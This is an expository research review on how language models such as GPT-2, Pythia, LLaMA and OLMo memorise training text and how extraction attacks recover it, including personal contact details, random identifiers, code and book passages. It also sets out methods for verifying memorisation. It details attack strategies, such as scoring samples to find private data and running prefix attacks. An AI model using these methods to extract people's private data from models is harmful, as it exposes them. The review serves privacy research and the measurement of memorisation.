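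The left-hand column matters most for near-empty prompts. All six of its figures come from the same 200,000 samples, which GPT-2 generated from the start token alone. Sorting them by perplexity gave 9 copies in 100, and sorting by the zlib score gave 59. The samples therefore contained plenty of memorised text, and the baseline did poorly mostly because sorting by perplexity failed to pick it out.

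Web-text prompts also raised the number of copies, from 9 to 39 with perplexity as the score. With the zlib score, they produced 67, the best result in the study. That was only eight more than the start token produced, and with 100 samples for each combination of prompt and score, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The advantage is clearer in the totals, which were 273 distinct copies for web-text prompts and 191 for the start token.

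Sampling with a falling temperature beat plain top-k sampling under only one of the six scores, and by a single sample. The more varied openings evidently made the text more varied, but did not put more copies near the top of the rankings.

The table counts a software licence the same as a phone number, so a score with a high hit rate may still find little sensitive text. The zlib score had the most hits, but they were mostly news headlines, licences and repeated strings from forums and wikis. Only one was a "high entropy" item, a random-looking string such as an identification code. The Small score found 13 of these and the Medium score 10, despite having fewer hits overall. The lowercase score tended to find headlines and error logs, which are full of capitals. An attacker looking for private data would therefore do better comparing GPT-2 with one of the smaller models than using zlib.

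The prompt also affected which kinds of memorised text the model produced. Top-k sampling from the start token mostly produced news, followed by forum and wiki entries, licences and the names of individuals. It produced fewer than five examples each of code, configuration files and random strings. Web-text prompts produced about thirty of each, and log files were their largest category. The start token produced more samples containing contact details, 20 compared with 12 for web-text prompts. The category counts for the separate methods do not quite add up to the study's overall counts, so only the large differences are reliable.

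Researchers still use this design to test new scores. *AttenMIA* (2026) prompts GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens, generates 256 more, and compares the older scores with one based on the model's attention. That score requires access to the model's internals, which the original attack did not need.

### What the model had memorised

Most of the 604 samples contained the kind of text that people copy across the web. News was the largest category, with 109 samples, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Licences and terms of use accounted for 54, as did lists of items such as countries or games. There were 50 working web addresses, 31 pieces of source code and 25 passages from religious works. A sample could belong to more than one category.

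Some of the text was personal. Outside the news stories, 46 samples named real people, and 32 contained contact details such as postal addresses, phone numbers, email addresses or social media accounts. One sample reproduced six people's usernames from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

The random strings are the strongest evidence of copying. The researchers found 21 number sequences that they estimated had at least 50 bits of entropy. Guessing one of these would take about a million billion attempts on average, so neither luck nor general patterns of English can explain them. One was a 128-bit identifier, such as software generates to label a file or a device. A Google search found it in three documents, only one of which was in GPT-2's training data.

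The nine random strings that GPT-2 memorised, each from a single training document, are between 10 and 87 characters long. The longest was also the least repeated, appearing ten times in its document. GPT-2 made about twelve passes over the data, so it processed that string roughly 120 times.

Email threads can produce this kind of repetition. Several memorised web addresses came from the emails of John Podesta, an American political adviser, which WikiLeaks had published. A sender may have used a link only once, but each reply quoted the earlier messages, so the link appeared tens of times in the same document.

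Many of the memorised headlines came from the American news site The Hill and followed the same distinctive template. It began with two words run together, as in "TrumpJesuit", and ended with "MORE" and "ADVERTISEMENT". The researchers found "TrumpJesuit" in no other context on the web. Once the model has generated such a token, very few continuations are plausible, which probably makes the rest of the passage easier to reproduce.

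GPT-2 sometimes combined unrelated memorised details. In one sample, it wrote a news story about a real 2013 murder and named someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Another sample began with the memorised biography of a pornography producer, then wrongly described a fashion model as a pornographic actress. No training document contained these combinations, so they are not memorised in the technical sense, but they could harm the people concerned more than an accurate copy would.

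The model also retained text that publishers had since removed from the web. Most examples were dull, such as error messages from a misconfigured web server that had since been fixed. But they show that text a model has memorised stays in the model after the original page is taken down.

The 256-token limit hid how much code GPT-2 could reproduce. The researchers gave some of the memorised samples back to GPT-2 as prompts and extended them with a method similar to beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once and extends the most probable ones. One snippet grew into an entire source file of 1,450 lines. They also recovered the complete Creative Commons and Project Gutenberg licences. An attacker can thus start with a near-empty prompt and use the model's own output for a prefix attack, without any outside knowledge. The copied code almost always came without its author's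 name or licence terms, which programmers often put at the top of a file or in a separate one.

### Repetition and model size

To find out how many repetitions GPT-2 needed to memorise a string, the researchers studied a single document from Pastebin, a site where people post plain text. Someone had used it to tag frequent Reddit users by topic, and it repeated the addresses of some Reddit discussions many times. Each address ended in a random six-character code and a title.

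In this prefix attack, the researchers gave each of the three models the text that preceded the code in the document, then generated 10,000 continuations with top-k sampling. If an address never appeared, they made the task easier by also supplying the six-character code and generating the rest with beam search.

| Occurrences in the document | XL | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with code |
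| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with code | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 | yes | with code | no |
| 51 | yes | with code | no |
| 35 | yes | with code | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17 | no | no | no |
| 17 | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no |

The largest model produced every address that occurred at least 33 times, including the random code. It produced none that occurred 17 times or fewer, even when given the code. The Medium model produced four of the listed addresses without help and four more with it. The Small model produced only the address that occurred 359 times, and only with help.

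Thirty-three repetitions were enough in this document, but GPT-2 had memorised the 87-character string after ten, so 33 is not a general threshold. The number of repetitions does not fully determine the outcome, since the Medium model failed on an address with 72 occurrences but succeeded, with help, on one with 35. The result also depends on the number of attempts. An address with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per sample has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples, so some failures may be addresses the model had memorised less strongly.

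The effect of model size is large, but the test measures it only roughly. Carlini and colleagues report that the largest model memorised more than 18 times as much as the smallest, while Carlini, summarising the same work, gives a factor of 10. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the test covered fewer than 30 addresses. They ran a much larger prefix attack on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data, using texts deliberately selected to include many duplicates. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of texts that the model continued correctly by 19 percentage points. This larger study supports the direction of the GPT-2 result but found a smaller difference, of two to five times, within a model family.

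### What a few words of context can do

In the test with the digits of π, greedy decoding produced 25 correct digits from the prompt "3.14159". Adding the words "pi is" to the prompt raised this to 799. Beam search produced 500 correct digits from "3.14159" alone, twenty times as many as greedy decoding but fewer than greedy decoding produced with the added words.

Given the prompt "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159", GPT-2 produced 824 digits of pi with greedy decoding. Although the digits of e are not part of pi, they presumably made the prompt look more like a page that lists mathematical constants to many places.

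The test shows how much a search with simple prompts can miss. A start token does not indicate that a list of constants should follow, and an attacker who doesn't know what the model has memorised cannot choose the words that would extract it. The test provides no evidence about rare text, because π appears in a great many documents.

### Why 604 is not a leakage rate

The researchers generated 600,000 samples and confirmed memorised text in 604 of them, or 0.1%. They call this "an extremely loose lower bound". GPT-2's actual rate of copying could be higher, because the researchers inspected only 1,800 samples, or 0.3% of the total, and the 0.1% figure counts the other 598,200 as if they contained no copies.

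A third of the inspected samples were memorised, but this proportion does not show how often GPT-2 copies training text overall. The researchers selected those samples because they looked like copies, so the proportion among the rest must be much lower. The study did not inspect a random selection, so nobody can tell how much lower. Removing near-duplicates also lowers the count. Several hundred samples contained the Vaughn Live guidelines, and each was a case of GPT-2 reproducing training text, but the rule against duplicates was designed to stop them from counting separately.

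The figure is an even worse measure of how much of its training data GPT-2 had memorised. Researchers have since tried to convert it into a share of the 40 gigabytes. Carlini, Lee and colleagues put the share at 0.00000015%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) put it at about 0.00001%, some 67 times as much, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Both groups treat their figure as a loose lower bound.

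In 2020, the labour of checking outputs with Google searches limited the attack. Nasr and colleagues replaced the searches with an automatic comparison. They assembled nine terabytes of web text as a stand-in for GPT-2's unpublished training data, prompted the model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and generated a billion tokens. They counted a passage as copied if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the collection exactly. By this test, 0.135% of the generated tokens belonged to copied passages, and the output contained 165,628 different copied strings of 50 tokens.

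Nasr and colleagues did not necessarily find 274 times as many passages as the earlier study. Strings of 50 tokens can overlap, and if each counts separately, one sample of 256 copied tokens contains 207 of them. About 800 such samples could account for the whole count, although most real copies are probably shorter, so there would be more of them. They also generated more than six times as much text. The similarity between 0.135% and the earlier 0.1% is a coincidence, since the first is a share of tokens and the second is a share of samples, very few of which were examined.

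Their figure is nevertheless much closer to a rate, because they tested everything the model generated. It omits copies shorter than 50 tokens and copies of pages missing from their collection. It was also measured with short Wikipedia prompts, and the rate from the start token alone may differ. Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of test on open models whose training data they could search directly. They concluded that the 2020 attack had recovered far more training text than anyone could verify by hand.

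## How a sample is shown to be memorised

Copied text and new text look alike in a batch of samples. Carlini and colleagues told them apart using Google searches and help from GPT-2's developers, who had the training data. Researchers without such help rely on the probabilities the model assigns to a sample, searches of the training data where it is public, and comparisons with text the model never saw.

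### Likelihood scores

The six GPT-2 scores are simple forms of membership inference, and researchers have since proposed many others. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, for example the lowest fifth, because even the least predictable words of a memorised text should have a fairly high probability. ReCaLL puts an unrelated text before the tested text and measures how much the tested text's likelihood changes.

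Researchers have disagreed about whether such scores work on large models, as Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) recount in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. Many early successes came from benchmarks that used older Wikipedia articles as members and articles from after the model's training as non-members. In 2024, Duan and co-authors drew members from the training part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and non-members from its test part, so the two groups were alike in date and subject. Existing scores often did little better than guessing. Meeus and co-authors then showed that on the older kind of benchmark, a classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly using only the words each text contained, without the language model. Some of the early successes may therefore have come from changes in topic rather than memorisation.

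Critics objected that Duan's design deliberately removes differences that normally exist between members and non-members, such as an article's date. Removing them is right when the goal is to prove that a model copied something, since a date is no evidence of copying. But Duan's members were ordinary training documents, most of which a model hardly memorises, whereas an extraction attack scores text the model generated. A score could fail on ordinary training documents and still be useful on generated text.

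Al Sahili and colleagues tested eleven scores on generated text. They took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens, each of which occurs only once in the Pile, and gave the first 50 tokens of each to GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile. The model generated 20 candidate endings for each passage, and the researchers used the scores to pick out the real one. In a separate confirmation step, they kept the most likely ending for each passage and measured how well each score separated real endings from wrong ones. The table gives seven of the eleven scores.

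| Score | Top pick is the real ending | Chance that a real ending outscores a wrong one | Real endings kept when 5% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 50.8% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| zlib | 50.1% | 82.2% | 36.6% |
| Min-K% | 51.0% | 83.9% | 38.3% |
| S-ReCaLL | 50.9% | 87.9% | 40.9% |
| ReCaLL | 50.8% | 68.8% | 16.5% |
| Lowercase | 43.7% | 68.7% | 17.0% |
| Min-K%++ | 47.3% | 55.7% | 6.5% |

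The best ranking score beat plain likelihood by only 0.2 percentage points. Nearly half of the top picks were wrong, although the benchmark's makers had chosen passages that are fairly easy to extract. This count is strict, since it treats an ending as wrong if it differs from the real one by a single token or copies a different training document. More elaborate scores also added almost nothing on other models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

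The confirmation step was more useful. Of the 1,000 top picks, about 508 were right and 492 wrong. A threshold on S-ReCaLL that lets through 5% of the wrong endings would keep about 208 right endings and 25 wrong ones. Nearly 90% of what remained would be right, but three-fifths of the right endings would be lost. Combining all the scores in a trained classifier did slightly better, but training it requires extractions already labelled as right or wrong, which an attacker rarely has.

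S-ReCaLL compares the likelihood of an ending with and without the real opening before it. Its advantage does not carry over directly to sampling from the start token, because no opening is then known to be real. The best score that does not need a real opening is only slightly better than likelihood.

This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 results, where the zlib score found far more copies than perplexity did. The reason is probably that repetitive loops, which had low perplexity in the GPT-2 samples without being memorised, are rare in short endings to real passages. Filtering out repetition is therefore useful for samples generated without a prompt, but more elaborate scores may add little after that.

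### Searching the training corpus

If the training data is public, a researcher can look for the sample in it. Reading trillions of tokens for every sample would take far too long, so search tools rely on an index built beforehand. Infini-gram, an indexing system that several of these tools use, is based on suffix arrays. A suffix array is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the six-word corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list looks like this:

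| Text from this position onwards | Position |
|---|---|
| cat sat on the mat | 2 |
| mat | 6 |
| on the mat | 4 |
| sat on the mat | 3 |
| the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| the mat | 5 |

The array stores only positions, because the corpus supplies the text. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent, as with "the" in the last two rows. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the array, works out whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and discards the other half. Repeating this about 43 times is enough to search an array of six trillion positions.

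The sorted order also makes it easy to find partial matches. Suppose a sample contains "the cat ran away". This phrase is not in the corpus, but in the list it would fall between "sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mat". The entry that shares the most opening words with it must be one of these two neighbours, so the software only has to check those two. Here the longest match from this starting point is two words, because the second neighbour also begins with "the cat" and the first shares no opening words.

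*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* introduces SimpleTrace, an open-source tool that uses such an index to check large batches of samples. It processes each sample in four steps:

1. At every token, it finds the longest span starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. It drops spans that lie inside longer ones, and any shorter than four tokens.
2. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span, and keeps the spans with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the sample's length in tokens, or 13 for a sample of 256 tokens. This removes common phrases that match many documents by chance.
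3. It retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each remaining span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, but only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

SimpleTrace also looks up the whole sample, in case all of it is a copy. SimpleTrace is modelled on an earlier tool, OLMoTrace, but adds the condition in the fourth step. OLMoTrace merges all overlapping spans, so if one document contained "born in Paris in 1950" and another "in 1950 and died in Rome", it would produce a life story that appears in no document.

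In a test on 360 passages from three training corpora, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time. Most of the computation goes into building the index. For the six trillion tokens of Dolma 3, the training data of the open model OLMo 3, this took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time, and the index fills 52 terabytes. Once the index was built, tracing 64 passages took 7.4 seconds.

This kind of search misses paraphrases. A match also proves only that the text is in the corpus, not that the model memorised it, because an output such as "Thank you!" will match any large corpus.

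### Why many studies require 50 tokens

To exclude such accidents, many studies count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. The SimpleTrace study searched the training data for its own test prompts, which were sentences that do not occur there in full. Their longest matching fragments averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and none exceeded 49. However, most of these sentences were short, which left little room for longer matches. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate the 50-token minimum on unseen text for their own models.

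Cooper and colleagues provide better evidence by repeating their Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B with endings of different lengths, using 5,000 passages from the training data and 5,000 later ones.

| Length of ending | Reproduced, training passages | Reproduced, later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

Guessing could thus account for most of the matches at one token, about 24% of them at ten tokens and almost none at 50.

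Cooper and colleagues therefore object to studies that rely on much shorter matches without a comparison, including *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), by Liu, Mireshghallah and co-authors. That paper counted every run of five or more words from a book. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could have supplied some of the matching words. A near-empty prompt cannot supply them, but a five-word match would still be weak evidence of memorisation.

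The 50-token rule is a convention, and it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A trivial sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100 is longer than 50 tokens, so it can count as memorised. Copying a phone number or a password may do the most harm, but these are much shorter than 50 tokens, so researchers who apply the rule strictly will miss them unless the model also copies the text around them.

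### When the training data is secret

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers search for the sample in a large snapshot of the web instead, as Nasr and colleagues did for GPT-2. This method misses text memorised from pages that are not in the snapshot, or from private or licensed material.

Aerni and co-authors (2025) took this approach with chat models and a ten-terabyte snapshot, counting matches of at least 50 characters, or only about 12 tokens. Their figures are lower bounds on how much of the output overlaps with the training data, as the SimpleTrace study points out, but they may overstate memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict 12 tokens without having memorised them. A snapshot can also produce misleading matches if it includes pages newer than the model, particularly pages that contain the model's own output.

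### Comparison with text the model never saw

A high likelihood and a match in the corpus are both compatible with the model having simply predicted the words. To rule this out, Cooper and colleagues apply the same extraction procedure to control texts, which resemble the candidate but cannot have been in the training data. The candidate counts as memorised only if its score is higher than such texts normally reach. With N controls, they calculate a p-value for the candidate s:

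p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has memorised a passage, and compares it with 99 control passages of the same kind and length. Each passage's score is the probability that the model continues its opening with its real ending. If two controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, then p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 3%. The researcher can call the passage memorised if they accept a 5% risk of a false claim, but not if they accept only 1%. At the 1% level, the passage must score higher than all 99 controls, which gives p = 1/100. This is the lowest p possible with 99 controls, and a 0.1% level requires at least 999.

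If the model had never seen the candidate, the candidate would be just another passage of the same kind as the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time. The 1s in the formula's numerator and denominator both count the candidate itself. Cooper and colleagues add the same 1s when they calculate the false-positive rate for 50-token endings. The model reproduced one of the 5,000 unseen endings, so they put the rate at 2/5,001, or 0.04%.

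Statisticians call this a conformal test. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the candidate and the controls must be exchangeable, meaning that an unseen candidate would be statistically indistinguishable from a control. The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about ten false claims of memorisation.

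Comparing training data with unseen text also shows whether prompts such as "repeat the following sentence" can reveal memorisation. When Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages, it reproduced 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of unseen ones. Since the rates are practically equal, success at this task is not evidence of memorisation.

One published method treats a quotation as memorised if an automatically optimised prompt, shorter than the quotation, makes the model produce it. This method can wrongly classify a quotation as memorised. In a test of a modified version, Llama 2 13B produced a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The optimised prompt for Brunson's sentence contained several of its words.

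Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces an ending, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated the exact probability of each Wikipedia ending under top-k sampling with k = 40. To keep false claims of memorisation to 0.1%, they required a probability above 0.95 for a ten-token ending, but only above 0.0000089 for a 50-token ending. After subtracting the expected false claims, they could show memorisation for 1.06% of the training passages with ten-token endings and 2.64% with 50-token endings, even though the model is far less likely to reproduce the longer endings.

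A control text that the model has seen makes the test too strict. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff, and removing them raised the share of passages shown to be memorised from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level. If controls are poorly matched and harder to predict than an unseen candidate would be, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many false claims of memorisation.

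### Memorised passages that nobody could sample

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book by the same author that came out after the model was trained. They slid a 100-token window along both books and calculated the probability that the 70B model would continue the first 50 tokens with the next 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold for the older one.

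The researchers first removed from the newer books any passages that quote older text, after checking each one by hand. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model has presumably memorised.

| Book in the training data | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
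|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

A probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ can be evidence of memorisation because it is spread over 50 tokens. It corresponds to an average probability of about 0.29 per token, or a perplexity of 3.5. New prose with a perplexity of 20 would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵ over the same length. A passage at the threshold is therefore far more predictable than ordinary writing, and no passage in the newer book by the same author was more predictable than that.

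A passage with a probability just above 10⁻²⁷ counts as memorised by this test, but even given the passage's real opening, a model would need about 3 × 10²⁷ attempts for a 95% chance of producing the rest. Beam search can recover text too. One form of it, which used about as much computation as 20 samples, recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

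The book results are less rigorous than the Wikipedia results in one respect. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent controls, and the threshold has no associated false-positive rate. Most passages that pass the threshold do so by a wide margin (last column of the table), which partly makes up for this. The method also found almost no memorised text in *Killer Instinct*, which suggests that it does not find memorisation everywhere.

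### When the model's own output selects the candidate

Cooper and colleagues started all their Wikipedia and book measurements from real 50-token openings, and chose the passages without regard to what the model would write. In a search with a near-empty prompt, by contrast, a passage becomes a candidate only after the model has generated it. They argue that their framework covers prompts unrelated to the text sought, but they do not work out how to choose controls for candidates that the model generated. The rest of this discussion is therefore inferred from their requirements.

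For a fair comparison, researchers need to select controls by the same rule that would have selected the candidate if it were not in the training data. A prompt-free sample is selected because the model generated it and it then ranked highly among many others. Human-written articles from after the training cutoff are not selected this way. Under top-k sampling, 89.6% of the unseen 50-token Wikipedia endings had a probability of exactly zero, because at least one token fell outside the top 40. A passage that the model generated with the same settings always has a probability above zero, so it would outrank about nine in ten of those controls even if it were not in the training data.

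Comparing the model with a second model does not remove this bias. On average, text sampled from a model has a higher log-probability under that model than under any other, whether or not the text is copied from the training data. Some gap between the two log-probabilities is therefore normal, and only an unusually large one suggests memorisation.

If the training data is public, a researcher could use the model's other samples as controls. The researcher would generate and rank them in the same way as the candidates, then keep only those that do not occur in the corpus, even in slightly altered form. A candidate that does occur in the corpus would count as memorised only if it scored higher than nearly all of these controls.

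This does not work if the data is secret, because nobody can confirm that a sample is absent from it. One alternative would be to search for the samples in two equally large collections of similar web pages, one from before the model's training cutoff and one from after it. The model cannot have copied the newer pages, so matches there would indicate how often samples match by chance. The researcher would have to remove newer pages that quote older text or contain language model output.

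Testing many samples also produces false claims by chance. At the 0.1% level, testing 200,000 samples would produce about 200 false claims if none were copies, slightly more than the 191 memorised samples that Carlini and colleagues found with the start token. Cooper and colleagues discuss a standard correction that would require about four million controls to keep the risk of any false claim among the 200,000 samples to 5%. They describe a less demanding correction, which limits the share of claims that are false, as a reasonable option for future work, but did not test it.

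Random strings, such as the 128-bit identifier that GPT-2 reproduced, avoid most of these difficulties. The chance of a model producing one by luck depends on how software generated the string, so researchers don't need control texts to estimate it.

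## What open base models reproduce without a prompt

Copying is easiest to measure in models that anyone can run, especially when the training data is also public. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of 17 such models, using very short prompts. In 2026, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* tested three newer models using only the start token as a prompt and compared the results with those of a prefix attack on the same models.

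### A billion tokens from each model

Nasr and colleagues took random five-token snippets from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and had each model continue them. Nine of the models had public training data, which the researchers searched directly. The other eight were semi-open, meaning anyone could download them but the developers had not released the training data. For these, the researchers searched the same nine terabytes of web text they used for GPT-2.

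The researchers again counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and ignored trivial strings such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers. To choose the length, they checked news articles written after the largest training set was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no passage longer than 25 tokens with that set, so the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

Several of the training sets include Wikipedia, so many of these near-empty prompts were also tiny pieces of training documents.

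The table leaves out GPT-2. The last two columns are in millions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of tokens in copies | Distinct 50-token strings | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Public training data* | | | | |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 0.81 | 4.4 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 1.4 | 0.578% | 0.84 | 4.1 |
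| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1.28 | 6.8 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1.31 | 6.8 |
| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1.60 | 7.2 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2.90 | 11.3 |
| *Semi-open* | | | | |
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Falcon | 40 | 0.122% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1.32 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.294% | 0.63 | 3.3 |
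| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2.93 | 16.7 |

The number of distinct copied strings is a better measure of how much training data a model reveals than the share of copied tokens, because a model that repeated a single licence would have a high share but reveal almost nothing. In every family, the larger model produced more distinct strings. The largest LLaMA produced 4.7 times as many as the smallest. The largest GPT-Neo produced a third more than the middle one, although its share of copied tokens was slightly lower.

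Models of similar size also differed a great deal. Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B are about equally capable, yet Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct strings. The web collection included part of Falcon's training data, so a closer match to Mistral's data seems unlikely to explain the gap. Nasr and colleagues attribute some of the variation to how long the models were trained. OPT had little training for its size and copied less than LLaMA, which had a great deal. The semi-open figures are lower bounds, so they are not strictly comparable with those for models whose training data the researchers could search in full.

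### Estimating how much remains unseen

New copied strings kept appearing at a nearly constant rate even after the models had generated several hundred billion tokens, so the researchers tried to estimate how many the models could reproduce in total.

Biologists have long faced the same problem. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) describes how Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find. This amounts to asking how likely the next butterfly is to be a new species if the trip catches only one, and how many species exist if the trip never ends.

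Mark and recapture is a familiar way to estimate how many passages a model has memorised. If a biologist marks 100 fish from a lake, puts them back, and later finds marks on 10 of 50 fish caught, the lake holds about 100 × 50 / 10 = 500 fish. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model reproduces some memorised passages more often than others. If half of a model's copies come from 10 common passages and the other half from 1,000 rare ones, two batches of 100 copies would each contain about 59 different passages, with about 12 appearing in both. The estimate would be 59 × 59 / 12 ≈ 290 passages, when the true number is 1,010.

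Nasr and colleagues therefore used a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. It doesn't need the passages to be equally common. If a sample contains N items, and n₁ kinds of item occur in it exactly once, then

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a model has produced ten copies: a software licence five times, a cookie notice three times, a news story once and a recipe once. Two texts appeared only once, so n₁ is 2 and N is 10, and the next copy has about a 20% chance of being something new. This is because, if each of the ten copies in turn had come last, only the news story and the recipe would have been new at that point, which is two cases out of ten.

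Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, give a real example with 30,902 sequences of speech sounds, of which 120 occurred only once. The chance of the next sequence being new is therefore 120 / 30,902, or 0.39%. They also warn that the method does not give the number of unseen kinds. In the example of the ten copies, the 20% might belong to two unseen passages or to two thousand.

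To estimate the total number of distinct passages from this chance, the researchers simulated further sampling. In the example, the next simulated copy has a 20% chance of being a new passage. If it is new, three of the eleven copies are one-offs, and the chance of another new passage rises to 27%. If it repeats the news story, only the recipe is still a one-off, and the chance falls to 9%. The simulation repeats this step many times and counts the distinct passages. Andersson (2022), in *Sequential Good-Turing and the Missing Species Problem*, found that this method beat an established alternative in some scenarios.

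For language models, the estimates were far too low. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B output, the simulation predicted 3.6 million distinct copied strings. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million. Three other estimators from ecology did worse, predicting between 2.3 and 2.5 million. The simulation became accurate for this model only once the sample contained about 500 million copied strings, counting repeats. A small sample contains very little information about passages much rarer than those already seen.

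Overlapping strings are another likely source of error. The formula assumes that items turn up independently, but one long copied passage produces many overlapping 50-token strings at once.

The estimates can rank models in the wrong order. The table gives Pythia 1.4B a higher estimated total than GPT-Neo 6B, but with much more sampling, Pythia began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo was found to have memorised more.

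### The start token against a real prefix

Neither the rates nor the estimates from 2023 show how the start token compares with a real prefix. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, by three researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, made that comparison on three base models:

- Comma has 7 billion parameters. Its training data is Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
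- DFM Decoder is Comma with further training on 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish collection called Dynaword and one-third from Common Pile.
- OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Its training data, Dolma 3, comes mostly from the web.

Each model started from five kinds of input:

- the start token alone
- the start token and one very common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by volunteers for a public collection
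- a sentence on a subject close to the training data, but from a source that the model had not seen
- the first 50 tokens of a randomly chosen training document

The researchers removed any sentence that appeared in full in the training data. For OLMo 3, this eliminated 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences, which shows how much ordinary language its six-trillion-token corpus contains.

For each kind of input, the researchers generated 10,000 samples of up to 256 tokens and used SimpleTrace to search the full training data for text matching each sample. The table gives the percentage of samples that contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, not counting repetitive loops.

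| Model and corpus searched | Start token | One common word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Real prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

In three of the four rows, the start token alone produced at least as many samples with long copies as real prefixes did. The difference is clear for Comma and very large for OLMo 3, but for DFM Decoder on Danish text it is small enough to be due to chance.

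Ordinary sentences produced far fewer copies, at most 2.8%, probably because few memorised passages follow a newly written sentence. With only the start token, the model can begin with whatever documents most often begin with, including licences and code. Related sentences led to more copies than everyday ones in every row. An academic sentence, for example, often led into the licence notice of an open-access journal.

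These rates are shares of samples, whereas the 2023 rates are shares of tokens. But a 50-token copy takes up about a fifth of a 256-token sample, so at least several per cent of the tokens OLMo 3 generated without a prompt must have been copies. That is well above the highest 2023 rate of 1.4%. The two studies differ in models, prompts and sampling settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

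### What the copies are

The researchers inspected 100 samples with matches for each model and kind of input, starting with complete copies and then taking the longest partial ones. An AI model sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked the result. With the start token alone, about half of Comma's long copies contained code, and about half contained licence or copyright notices, with some overlap. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises or other code. DFM Decoder's Danish copies were formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, announcing auctions, rentals, sales and estate settlements.

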